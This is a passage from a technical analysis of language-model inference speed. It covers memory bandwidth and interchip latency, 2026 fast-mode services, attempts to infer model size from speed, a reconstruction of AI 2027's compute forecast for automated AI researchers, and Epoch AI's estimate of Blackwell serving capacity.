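| Memory | Reading the weights | Tokens/s at δ = 0.2 µs | at 1 µs | at 1.5 µs | at 5 µs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
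| HBM3e | 0.79 ms | 1,150 | 860 | 740 | 370 |
| HBM4 | 0.18 ms | 3,980 | 1,810 | 1,350 | 480 |
| 3D-stacked DRAM | 0.11 ms | 5,520 | 2,070 | 1,490 | 500 |
| SRAM only | 0.03 ms | 9,750 | 2,470 | 1,680 | 520 |

SRAM has 29 times the bandwidth of HBM3e. Replacing HBM3e with SRAM makes the model more than eight times as fast if each exchange takes 0.2 microseconds, but only 40% faster if each takes 5 microseconds. The exchanges take as long in total as reading the weights when each lasts 2.1 microseconds with HBM3e, 0.5 with HBM4, or 0.07 with SRAM. Davies and colleagues say that delays must be around one microsecond to make high bandwidth worthwhile, but this threshold falls as memory gets faster.

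The delay also determines how many chips should share a layer. With HBM3e, 128 chips whose exchanges take 10 microseconds still generate text almost three times as fast as 8 chips whose exchanges take 0.2 microseconds, because 8 chips take so long to read the weights. With SRAM, the group of 128 is faster only if its exchanges take less than about 1.3 microseconds.

For the faster types of memory, the study reports 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second per user, even at a context of 128K. Reaching 10,000 is much harder, because each token must be finished in 100 microseconds, which is enough time for 66 exchanges of 1.5 microseconds each. A model with three exchanges per layer could then have at most 22 layers, even if reading its weights took no time. Davies and colleagues conclude that 10,000 tokens per second will require smaller models, shorter contexts, or algorithms that do more of the decoding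 in parallel.

### What SRAM costs in throughput

SRAM makes a model fast for one user but leaves little room for others. A request to Llama 3.1 405B with 4,096 tokens of context needs about 1.06 gigabytes of cache. One HBM3e chip can hold about 90 such caches, while each cache takes up two SRAM chips. The SRAM system also needs about 790 chips just to hold the weights, and at the study's assumed 800 watts per chip, those chips draw over 600 kilowatts.

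An operator with HBM can use the spare memory for larger batches. For Llama 3 70B on 128 baseline chips at a short context, Davies and colleagues find that lowering each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second increases throughput per watt almost 30-fold. When users accept low speeds, SRAM and wafer-scale systems produce little more than a tenth as many tokens per unit of cost as the other designs. Near the maximum speed, the order reverses, and the wafer-scale system produces at least ten times as many tokens per watt as HBM3e.

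The power estimate probably overstates how much power SRAM chips would use. It assumes every chip draws its full 800 watts, even though most chips in a large pipeline would be idle when there are few requests. Reading from SRAM also takes much less energy. Patel and Singh put the energy for an off-chip memory access at 100 to 1,000 times that for an SRAM access. But an operator would still have to buy all the chips, including the idle ones.

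### How close real hardware comes

The revised version of the study, Davies, Crago and colleagues' *LIMINAL* (2025), reports that its performance model's predictions differ from measurements of language models on existing hardware by 7.6% on average. The first version's predictions were much less accurate. It predicted that one matrix multiplication from Llama 3.1 405B would take 146 microseconds on an H100, but the measured time was 736 microseconds. Davies and colleagues blamed the software, which took time to launch each operation and did not fetch data early enough.

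Chen's measurements of single-request decoding show how much speed ordinary software can lose. Across all the models and context lengths tested, the H100 reached a median of 26% of the speed its memory allows, the A100 28%, the L40S 52% and the L4 69%. Long contexts lowered this percentage even on the L4, the slowest chip, which fell from 74% at 2,048 tokens to 35% at 16,384 when running Mistral 7B. The time needed to launch operations can't easily explain that drop, because a longer context makes the operations larger without adding more of them. Slow handling of the cache is a more likely cause.

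Chen also tested shrinking the weights from 16 bits to 4, which should make decoding almost four times as fast. On the L4, one program cut the time per token from 62.3 to 59.4 milliseconds, another to 45.2 and a third to 17.4. All three stored the same model at 4 bits, so the differences came from how well each program used the smaller weights. An error of 7.6% is plausible for carefully tuned software, but a forecaster shouldn't expect it from every system.

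### Fast services in 2026

Some of the fastest commercial services use wafer-scale chips from Cerebras. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls an October 2024 demonstration of these chips running Llama 3.1 70B at 2,000 tokens per second. That is close to the study's limit for 128 baseline chips.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, its first model on these chips. It generates more than 1,000 tokens per second, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026). The model is a smaller version of the company's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and its context is limited to 128,000 tokens. Davies and colleagues recommend both concessions for high speed. OpenAI also wrote that GPUs still deliver the most cost-effective tokens for broad use, which is consistent with the study's findings on throughput.

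Larger models followed within months. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model, ran at 981 tokens per second in a test by Artificial Analysis. That was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud provider, which used GPUs, and 23 times the median. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) says that only selected customers had access at first. The speeds reported for these two models are between half and two thirds of 1,500 tokens per second, the low end of the study's range for faster memory.

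Anthropic instead sells a fast mode that runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast with a different configuration. *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a page from Vercel, a cloud company that resells access to the model, describes this as allocating more compute to each request. Several details fit Pope's explanation that fast services use smaller batches. The developer version of Anthropic's *Fast mode* page says the gain is in output speed, not in the time before the first token. Smaller batches would have this effect, since they speed up decoding but do little for prefill. The customer version says fast and standard requests keep separate caches, so a user who switches mid-conversation has to pay to process the whole context again. This suggests that the two kinds of request go to different groups of chips.

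Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 launched at $150 per million output tokens, compared with $25 at standard speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Opus 4.8, the fast price was $50 and the standard price was still $25, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. The fast price thus fell from six times the standard price to twice, for the same gain in speed. The new ratio is much closer to the one implied by Steinhardt's k² rule, under which a speedup of k² (here 2.5) multiplies cost by k (about 1.6). The drop could reflect a smaller profit margin, a cheaper way to run the service, or both. In November 2026, fast output cost $40 per million tokens for Opus 5.5 and $80 for Claude Fable 5.2.

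The table collects speeds for models from 2026. The standard speed of Opus 4.6 comes from Edwards (2026), *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*. The figures for Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from two articles by the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. tbreak's *OpenAI Ultrafast mode GPT-5.6 Sol* reports Cerebras's comparison with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which favors Cerebras's own product. Numbers marked "about" are calculated from a published ratio, such as "2.5 times as fast", and are less certain.

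| Model | Standard service (tokens/s) | Fast service (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | about 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | about 150 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | about 132 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54 | 750 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | – | over 1,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 43 | about 146 on GPUs, 981 on Cerebras |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | – |

The standard speeds are all between 43 and 78 tokens per second, even though the models come from different companies and run on different hardware. In 2024, leading providers served Llama 3.1 405B at about 56 tokens per second. Chips have improved much since then, but providers seem to have used most of the improvement for larger models, longer contexts or lower costs rather than to raise standard speeds.

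Time per task has become a common measure of speed for the newest models. The November 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* uses it in place of tokens per second, so it gives no user speeds for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models. At its maximum effort setting, Fable 5.2 has the highest score and takes 41.5 minutes per task, while Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 37. These times can't be converted into user speeds because they also depend on how many tokens a model writes. A slightly earlier edition ranked output speed and listed Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 as the fastest, though neither was near the top in ability.

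Cerebras' comparison shows how the two measures differ. The company rates GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast as 11 times as fast as Fable 5. But on a difficult 2,500-question exam, Sol took 11 hours and Fable 5 took 78, about seven times as long.

### Guessing a model's size from its speed

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders try to infer them by running the speed limit backwards. If a user receives a token every t seconds, each forward pass yields g tokens and the chips together read M bytes per second, then the weights read in one pass can't exceed

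$$W \leq g\,M\,t$$

Without speculative decoding, g is 1. In fast mode, Claude Opus 5 generates a token about every 7.6 milliseconds. In that time, eight H100s can read 203 gigabytes, or about 400 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The 72 chips of a GB200 NVL72 rack can read 4.4 terabytes, or almost 9 trillion parameters. An outsider who doesn't know which chips Anthropic uses therefore can't tell whether the limit is 400 billion or 9 trillion parameters.

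The result is also only an upper limit. A provider can serve a small model slowly, so a low speed doesn't show that a model is large. The fast version of a service therefore gives a tighter limit than the standard one. At standard speed, the same calculation for Opus 5 would allow two and a half times as many parameters.

Larger groups of linked chips have made it harder to infer a model's size from its speed. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, while a GB200 rack holds nearly 14 terabytes, about 21 times as much. Reading the entire memory takes about 24 milliseconds in both cases, because each chip's capacity and bandwidth have grown together. The rack can therefore run a model about 21 times as large at the same speed, as long as exchanges between chips don't become the limit. Before such racks existed, an operator could split a very large model over several eight-chip machines in a pipeline,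 but each token then had to wait while the machines read their shares of the weights one after another. An ordinary speed of 50 tokens per second was therefore evidence against a model with many trillions of parameters, but it no longer is. That evidence was imperfect even then, because expert parallelism lets machines work on the same layer over a slower network, as DeepSeek's do.

Batch size adds more uncertainty. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes tests of the model MiniMax M3 on four AMD chips. Each token took 22.1 milliseconds with 32 simultaneous requests and 48.8 with 128. Someone who saw only the slower speed and assumed a batch of 32 would think the model was about twice its real size. Software also affects speed. With 32 requests, the first version of the same service took 69.1 milliseconds per token, three times as long as the improved version.

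Speculative decoding has the opposite effect and makes a model look smaller. In *Theoretical limits can expose inference problems*, onusoz (2026) calculated a limit of 28 tokens per second for a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which then ran at 35 to 50 with speculative decoding. Not knowing whether the weights are stored at 4 or 8 bits adds another factor of two to the uncertainty. For mixture-of-experts models, it's also unclear whether the speed reflects the active or the total parameters, because that depends on the batch size.

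An outsider can't reliably get around these problems by comparing a closed model with an open one, because the same model runs at very different speeds on different services. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and runs at 78 tokens per second. If speed were inversely proportional to active parameters, Opus 5, at 53 tokens per second, would have about 72 billion. The same method gives Kimi K2.6 90 billion active parameters at the median provider, 26 billion at the fastest GPU provider and 4 billion on Cerebras.

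Prices can provide a second estimate of active parameters. DeepSeek's decoding cost about $0.30 per million tokens for a model with 37 billion active parameters. If the cost per token grew in proportion to active parameters, the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Opus 4.8 would cover decoding with a model of about 3 trillion, assuming no profit. If 85% of the price were margin, as in DeepSeek's hypothetical calculation, the estimate would fall to about 460 billion. Different chips, longer contexts or smaller batches would also change the estimate.

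Price and speed are also not independent clues, because a provider can trade one for the other. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* notes that leading developers now sell batch, standard, priority and fast versions of the same model. Applying the price method to the fast mode of Opus 4.6, which costs $150 per million tokens, would suggest that it is six times as large as the standard version, even though both use the same weights.

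## AI 2027: how many copies of a model, and at what speed

*AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025) is a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research during 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. The scenario relies on a calculation of how many copies of a model would run, and how fast, given an assumed model, stock of chips and batch size.

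Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how many AI researchers OpenBrain could run. It projects 300,000 copies (requests in progress, not instances) in the first quarter of 2027, each generating 230 tokens per second, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the fourth quarter.

### From the world's chips to 4,000 hypothetical ones

Dean counts chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on arithmetic speed. He expects the world's stock to grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. That is a factor of 2.25 per year, of which better chips contribute 1.35 and higher production 1.65. HBM and advanced packaging are the bottlenecks in production. In his forecast, the leading company's share rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20%, which gives it an average of 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 and 15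 million in the fourth.

OpenBrain uses 6% of its chips to run AI researchers, or about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the start of the year and 1 million at the end. Dean calls his breakdown of the company's internal use a best guess and not an informed forecast. At a given speed, the number of copies is proportional to this share, so a 3% share would mean half as many copies.

Dean expects leading companies to use AI to design their own inference chips, and he describes a hypothetical one with 60 times the silicon area of an H100 and 100 times its arithmetic speed. It has 17.8 terabytes of HBM and reads 720 terabytes per second, which is about the memory and bandwidth of 90 B200s. OpenBrain has 4,000 of these chips in the first quarter and 10,000 in the fourth. They have twice as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as an H100, so Dean gets twice as many tokens from the same number of H100-equivalents.

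The chip's memory figure of 17.8 terabytes doesn't match Dean's description of 360 memory stacks of 24 gigabytes each, which total 8.6 terabytes. To reach 17.8 terabytes, each of the 360 stacks would need to hold about 49 gigabytes.

Dean assumes the model has 10 trillion dense-equivalent parameters, meaning that it takes as much compute to run as a dense model of that size. He starts from an estimate of 200 billion active parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and multiplies by the square root of 1,000, because he expects training runs to be about 1,000 times as large as GPT-4's. This gives 6.3 trillion, which he raises to 10 trillion. The model shrinks to 5 trillion parameters in the third quarter and 2 trillion in the fourth, as OpenBrain learns to get the same abilities from smaller models.

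### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

At 4 bits per parameter, the 10 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes. If one chip holds a whole instance and Dean sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, 11 terabytes remain for KV caches. He assumes a context of 20,000 tokens, a model width of 50,000 and 250 layers, so each cache takes up

$$20{,}000 \times 50{,}000 \times 250 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 25\times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}$$

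This is the usual cache formula at half a byte per number, with a factor of 0.1 for the tenfold saving Dean expects from shared keys and values. He mentions the saving only in a footnote, but without it each cache would take up 250 gigabytes and a chip would have room for 44 copies instead of 440.

The saving is modest, since Llama 3 70B already achieves an eightfold one and DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache is, by the same formula, 25 times smaller than the full version. The dimensions also fit the model reasonably well, since a dense transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, or 7.5 trillion here.

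With 440 copies, the chip reads 16 terabytes in 22 milliseconds to generate one token for each copy, so each copy runs at 45 tokens per second. At the opposite extreme, Dean spreads one instance over ten chips and gives it only 10 requests. The ten chips read 5.3 terabytes at 7,200 terabytes per second, which takes 0.74 milliseconds and allows 1,350 tokens per second for each request. OpenBrain's 4,000 chips could therefore run 1.76 million copies at 45 tokens per second or 4,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second.

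Dean's forecast lies between these extremes because he assumed a roughly even preference for copies and speed. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figures for the first quarter follow exactly if each instance spans four chips and serves 300 requests. Each instance then has 5 terabytes of weights and 7.5 terabytes of caches. Its four chips read 2,880 terabytes per second, so reading all 12.5 terabytes takes 4.34 milliseconds per step, which gives 230 tokens per second. At 300 copies per instance, 1,000 instances run 300,000 copies.

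In the later quarters, 1,000 instances also fit, with each instance spread over 6, 8 and then 10 chips. The table's last column gives the share of the chips' peak 4-bit arithmetic speed that Dean's figures would require if the model were dense.

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Dean's speed (tokens/s) | Reconstructed speed (tokens/s) | Model size (parameters) | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
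| First | 300,000 | 230 | 230 | 10 trillion | 86% |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 288 | 10 trillion | 97% |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 384 | 5 trillion | 56% |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 450 | 2 trillion | 26% |

The reconstruction keeps the cache at 25 gigabytes even after the model shrinks to a fifth of its size. A smaller model would normally have a smaller cache, so the fourth-quarter speed may be too low. Dean's summary gives higher figures for the end of 2027, about 1 million copies at 500 words per second. These figures imply 2.6 times as many tokens as his table, and he doesn't explain the difference.

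Memory capacity limits the number of copies only at low speeds. The hypothetical chip takes 25 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so above about 40 tokens per second it can't read all of it for every token. At 230 tokens per second, the weights and caches fill only 12.5 of the 71 terabytes on four chips. If each chip had only 8.6 terabytes, the number of copies at the slow extreme would drop from 440 to about 73, but the central forecast would not change.

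### Arithmetic and communication

Dean calculates speed from bandwidth alone. This is usually safe for small batches, but his batches are large, and his chip has relatively little arithmetic speed for its bandwidth. In the second quarter, a dense model would need 97% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. At a more realistic 40% of peak, the 300,000 copies of the first quarter would run at about 107 tokens per second instead of 230.

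A mixture-of-experts model would avoid this problem but need more memory. Dean's example of a model with 10 trillion dense-equivalent parameters has 2.5 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion in total. It needs a quarter of the dense model's arithmetic, but a batch of 300 uses nearly all the experts, so the chips must read 10 terabytes of weights instead of 5. Speed falls to 165 tokens per second. Dean's table describes the models as 8-bit, but his calculation uses 4 bits. With 8-bit weights and caches, the speed would be 115 tokens per second.

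Communication between chips matters most at high speeds. Dean assumes that it causes no bottleneck and is "relatively confident" that a fuller treatment would not change his curves significantly. But a model with 250 layers and three or four exchanges per layer needs 750 to 1,000 exchanges per token. The next table adds the delay from these exchanges to the memory time, using the range of delays from the studies by Erdil and by Davies and colleagues.

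| Delay per exchange | Added time per token | Fast extreme (tokens/s) | Central forecast (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,350 | 230 |
| 0.2 µs | 0.15–0.20 ms | 1,060–1,120 | 220–223 |
| 1 µs | 0.75–1.00 ms | 575–670 | 187–196 |
| 1.5 µs | 1.13–1.50 ms | 450–540 | 171–183 |

If each exchange takes one microsecond, the exchanges in the fast case take at least as long as all the memory reads, and the speed falls by half or more. At the 2.37 microseconds that *Every Microsecond Matters* measured on GB200 chips, the speed would be 320 to 400 tokens per second. Dean's confidence is therefore reasonable for the central forecast, where the speed falls by 15–19% at one microsecond, but not for the fast end of his curve.

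Using fewer chips per instance wouldn't remove the delay. Dean estimates that a wafer yields about 28 working chips of H100 size, so a device with 60 times the area of an H100 would need silicon from about two wafers. Its parts would still have to exchange results, even if a whole instance fit on one device.

### Longer contexts and prompts

A context of 20,000 tokens is four times DeepSeek's average in February 2025, but an agent that works on a large codebase for hours may need far more. At 100,000 tokens, each cache would take up 125 gigabytes. OpenBrain could then run the 300,000 copies at 68 tokens per second, or 60,000 copies at the original 230. With DeepSeek's degree of compression, it could run 150,000 at that speed.

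The calculation also assumes that every copy is always decoding. Researchers' prompts contain code, papers and experimental results, which the model has to process before it can generate text, a step called prefill. DeepSeek used about 42% of its active machines for prefill. If OpenBrain needed the same share, its remaining chips could support about 174,000 copies instead of 300,000. But a copy that is waiting for an experiment needs no bandwidth, so more copies could be working on research than are generating tokens at any moment. Speculative decoding, which Dean leaves out, would also raise the speed if the chips had spare arithmetic capacity.

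### Why copies and speed are not interchangeable

In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model in March 2027, somewhat fewer than in the supplement. AI Futures Project treats them as equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. But this workforce speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labor.

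One bottleneck is work that has to happen in order. A researcher often needs the result of one experiment to choose the next, and a training run that takes a month still takes a month however fast the researcher thinks. If waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of a project, even infinitely fast thinking can speed it up at most tenfold. Extra copies can explore other ideas while they wait, but they have to divide the work, avoid duplicating it and combine their results.

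Experiments also need chips. By Dean's figures, OpenAI used about 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024, or 10 for each of the 1,000 employees he assumes it had. In early 2027, OpenBrain devotes 14% of its chips to experiments, or about 3.3 H100-equivalents per copy. Dean puts the copies' thinking speed at about 20 times that of humans, so each copy has only a sixth of an H100 for each human's worth of thinking it does. He keeps the share of chips for running researchers at 6% for this reason, and raises the share for experiments to 35% by the end of the year.

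*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp has 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 employees, none better than today's median, and a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 employees, all as good as the best human researchers, and 50 years. AutomatedCorp represents AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, a figure that includes a factor of three for working around the clock.

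Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. He argues that the step up to AutomatedCorp should therefore speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is about 20-fold. He assumes that output grows with the number of workers raised to the power of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers, and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. At an exponent of 0.3, 50 times as many workers produce only 3.2 times as much. If they also worked 50 times as fast, output would rise about 160-fold, so his guess of 20 implies that the fixed supply of computing power prevents most of the gain.

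The table applies these exponents to Dean's chips and shows how much the best use of the hardware depends on the returns to extra workers. It assumes 4,000 chips, three exchanges per layer and a delay of one microsecond, and leaves out the arithmetic limit and the supply of chips for experiments. Output is scaled so that Dean's central configuration equals 1. An exponent of 1 would mean that only the total number of tokens matters.

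| Copies | Speed (tokens/s) | Output at exponent 1 | At exponent 0.7 | At exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,760,000 | 44 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 300,000 | 196 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 558 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 4,000 | 670 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If extra copies add as little as Greenblatt assumes for large workforces, OpenBrain would do better with 40,000 copies at nearly three times the speed. Dean expects companies to shift toward fewer, faster copies in 2028, but by this calculation they would already have reason to do so in early 2027.

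Faster and more numerous workers might help much less than Greenblatt thinks. He considers an analogy with wheat, which needs both land and water. A farm with a hundredth of the water would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times the water would hardly increase the harvest. He doubts that AI research is at such a point, because the field kept progressing while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years. A commenter on the Greenblatt and Lifland essay replied that the true bottleneck may be the number of experiments near the largest feasible scale, which didn't grow over that period.

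The scenario's later speedups depend much more on the AI's ability than on how many tokens it generates. Between the first and fourth quarters of 2027, the output of Dean's projected AI workforce rises 3.7-fold, from 69 million to 258 million tokens per second, while the multiplier on research progress rises from 4 to 2,000 as the AI improves from a superhuman coder to a superintelligence. A twofold error in the number of copies is small by comparison.

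### What has changed since 2025

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* originally gave 2027 as the most likely year for AI that matches human abilities, although the median estimates were somewhat later. The dates and the model of AI progress have since been revised. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) estimated that progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) put it at 70–90%.

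The August update would put full automation of coding in mid-2027 instead of March if progress ran at 75% of the predicted pace. The authors' own forecasts are later. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's newer scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments intervene.

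The August revision also adds the time OpenBrain needs to train a new model with a better algorithm before benefiting from it, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspects that the forecasting model omits other serial steps, so in a quarter of his simulations he sets a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts.

Most of Dean's hardware inputs have held up well. The table compares them with figures from two 2026 Epoch AI publications, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, using OpenAI as the leading company. The figure for the largest known training run also comes from Epoch AI.

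| Input | AI 2027 and its supplement | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million in operation |
| Leading company's stock in 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 1 million on average | Rose from 0.4 to 1.7 million |
| Leading company's compute spending in 2026 | $30–40 billion | About $50 billion planned |
| Leading company's power, end of 2026 | 6 gigawatts | 5–6 gigawatts expected |
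| Largest training run by early 2026 (operations) | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Customers have used a larger share of computing power than Dean expected. He assigned 30% of the leading company's computing power in 2025 to external deployment, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its own to serve its products. If that continues, real companies like OpenBrain will have less left for AI researchers and their experiments than he forecast.

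Dean's decision to measure inference in bandwidth also looks sound. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. But his assumed ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic is still higher than most hardware provides. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes per second, or roughly one H100's bandwidth for each H100-equivalent sold. That is half the ratio of Dean's chip, while Nvidia's Rubin has about three quarters of it.

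The cost of memory is a greater risk to the forecast. Dean expects his chip to cost about $400,000 to manufacture, with HBM making up most of that. According to Epoch AI, demand for HBM has since exceeded supply, and prices rose sharply in early 2026. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that memory's share of spending on AI chip components had already risen from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

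The smaller training runs could raise the forecast speed. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations is 25 times as large as GPT-4's, so Dean's square-root rule would give a model with about 1 trillion dense-equivalent parameters instead of 10 trillion. With the same caches, 300,000 copies of it could run at up to 360 tokens per second on the hypothetical chips. Dean's speed for early 2027 could therefore be too low if smaller models are capable enough for the research.

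## Epoch's estimate of what the world's Blackwell chips could serve

Dean's forecast concerns a fictional company and a chip that doesn't exist. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI (2026) applied the same kind of arithmetic to 3.4 million chips that Nvidia had already sold. It estimated that they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on prompt length. It also estimated that demand was growing about three times as fast as supply.

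Epoch AI's estimate covers the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumes that all of them are in NVL72 racks, 27,000 with GB200s and 21,000 with GB300s. Each rack reads 576 terabytes per second from memory. A GB200 rack performs 720 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second, and a GB300 rack performs 1.5 times as many.

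All of these racks serve Kimi K2.6, an open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The model compresses its KV cache as DeepSeek-V3 does, so at 8 bits per number the cache needs only 35 kilobytes per token of context.

Each request produces 1,000 output tokens from 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens. Prompts average about 6,000 tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, and about 25,000 for coding agents. Long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand. Every user must receive at least 35 tokens per second, roughly the speed at which Moonshot itself served the model.

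### One batch on one rack

A batch of b requests with S input tokens each starts with prefill, for which the arithmetic takes

$$t_{\text{prefill}} = bS\left(\frac{2N}{C_4}+\frac{2\,(d_k+d_v)\,\bar{S}\,H\,L}{C_8}\right)$$

Here N is the number of active parameters, and C₄ and C₈ are the rack's 4-bit and 8-bit operations per second. The second term accounts for attention. For every earlier token, each of the H heads in each of the L layers does one multiplication and one addition for each of the d_k numbers in a key and each of the d_v numbers in a value. S̄ is the average number of tokens that a prompt token attends to.

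Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers with 64 heads each, and each key and value has 128 numbers. For 8,000 input tokens on a GB200 rack, computation with the parameters takes 0.71 milliseconds per request. Attention adds 0.18 milliseconds if each token attends only to the text before it, or 0.36 if the formula uses the full prompt length for every token. Both totals round to 1 millisecond, the figure Epoch AI uses. Memory hardly matters at this stage because the rack reads the weights once for the whole batch, in 0.87 milliseconds.

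Decoding requires 1,000 forward passes, and reading the weights on every pass takes a total of 868 milliseconds. Each pass also reads nearly 300 megabytes of cache per request, which adds 0.5 milliseconds per request over the whole answer. The memory time for b requests is therefore 868 + 0.5b milliseconds.

The arithmetic for decoding takes less time. Compressed attention uses vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128, so it needs four times as many operations per earlier token as in prefill. Over 1,000 output tokens, each request takes 0.28 milliseconds, 0.19 for attention and 0.09 for the parameters. Epoch AI first gives this time as 0.3b milliseconds and describes it as the time for one decoding step, but later uses 0.5b when it combines the two stages. Its formulas give 0.3b, but for the whole answer rather than a single step.

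### Chunked prefill

Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy and leaves memory mostly idle, while decoding does the opposite. Chunked prefill uses both at once. The serving program cuts new prompts into pieces and adds a piece to each decoding pass, so that the weights the rack has just read for decoding also serve the prompt. If the overlap is perfect, a batch takes as long as either all its arithmetic or all its memory traffic, whichever is longer:

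$$t_{\text{cycle}} = \max\left(1.3\,b,\ 869+0.5\,b\right)\ \text{ms}$$

The two times are equal at a batch of about 1,090 requests, though this number is sensitive to rounding and would be closer to 1,300 with 0.89 milliseconds for prefill instead of 1. Epoch AI gets 870 because it uses 1.5b for the arithmetic. Beyond this point, a larger batch makes each user wait longer without increasing output. The rack's maximum output is 1,000 tokens per 1.3 milliseconds, or 770,000 per second, compared with 670,000 by Epoch AI's figures.

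At 1,090 requests, a batch takes 1.4 seconds with chunked prefill and 2.5 seconds without it, so the technique raises throughput by about three quarters. In practice it saves somewhat less time, because the program can merge the multiplications by the weights but has to run attention separately, since every request has its own cache. Epoch AI's final numbers allow for this and include speculative decoding, which it expects to triple decoding throughput as long as memory is the limit. Its resulting estimate for a GB200 rack is 610,000 tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another.

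### Fitting the model to 111 test runs

The formulas ignore communication between chips, software overhead and uneven use of experts. To correct for these, Epoch AI used measurements from InferenceX, a public benchmark by SemiAnalysis that runs open models on many kinds of AI chips. Epoch fitted three corrections to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, so that the formulas predicted the time to the first token and the time for each later token as closely as possible. It minimized the median error instead of the average so that a few badly configured runs would not distort the result.

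In the best fit, the chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per pass. The low bandwidth figure also covers communication, which the model doesn't include separately. Without these corrections, the model predicted speeds five times too high on average. The corrections have a smaller effect on the estimate for a full rack, lowering it from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

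The next table shows where the difference comes from. It applies the three corrections to the formula above, assuming a GB200 rack, 8,000 input tokens and no speculative decoding.

| Requests per rack | Uncorrected throughput (tokens/s) | Corrected throughput (tokens/s) | Corrected user speed (tokens/s) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 12,400 | 124 | 8.8 times |
| 1,000 | 730,000 | 105,000 | 105 | 7.0 times |
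| 5,000 | 769,000 | 308,000 | 62 | 2.5 times |
| 10,000 | 769,000 | 400,000 | 40 | 1.9 times |

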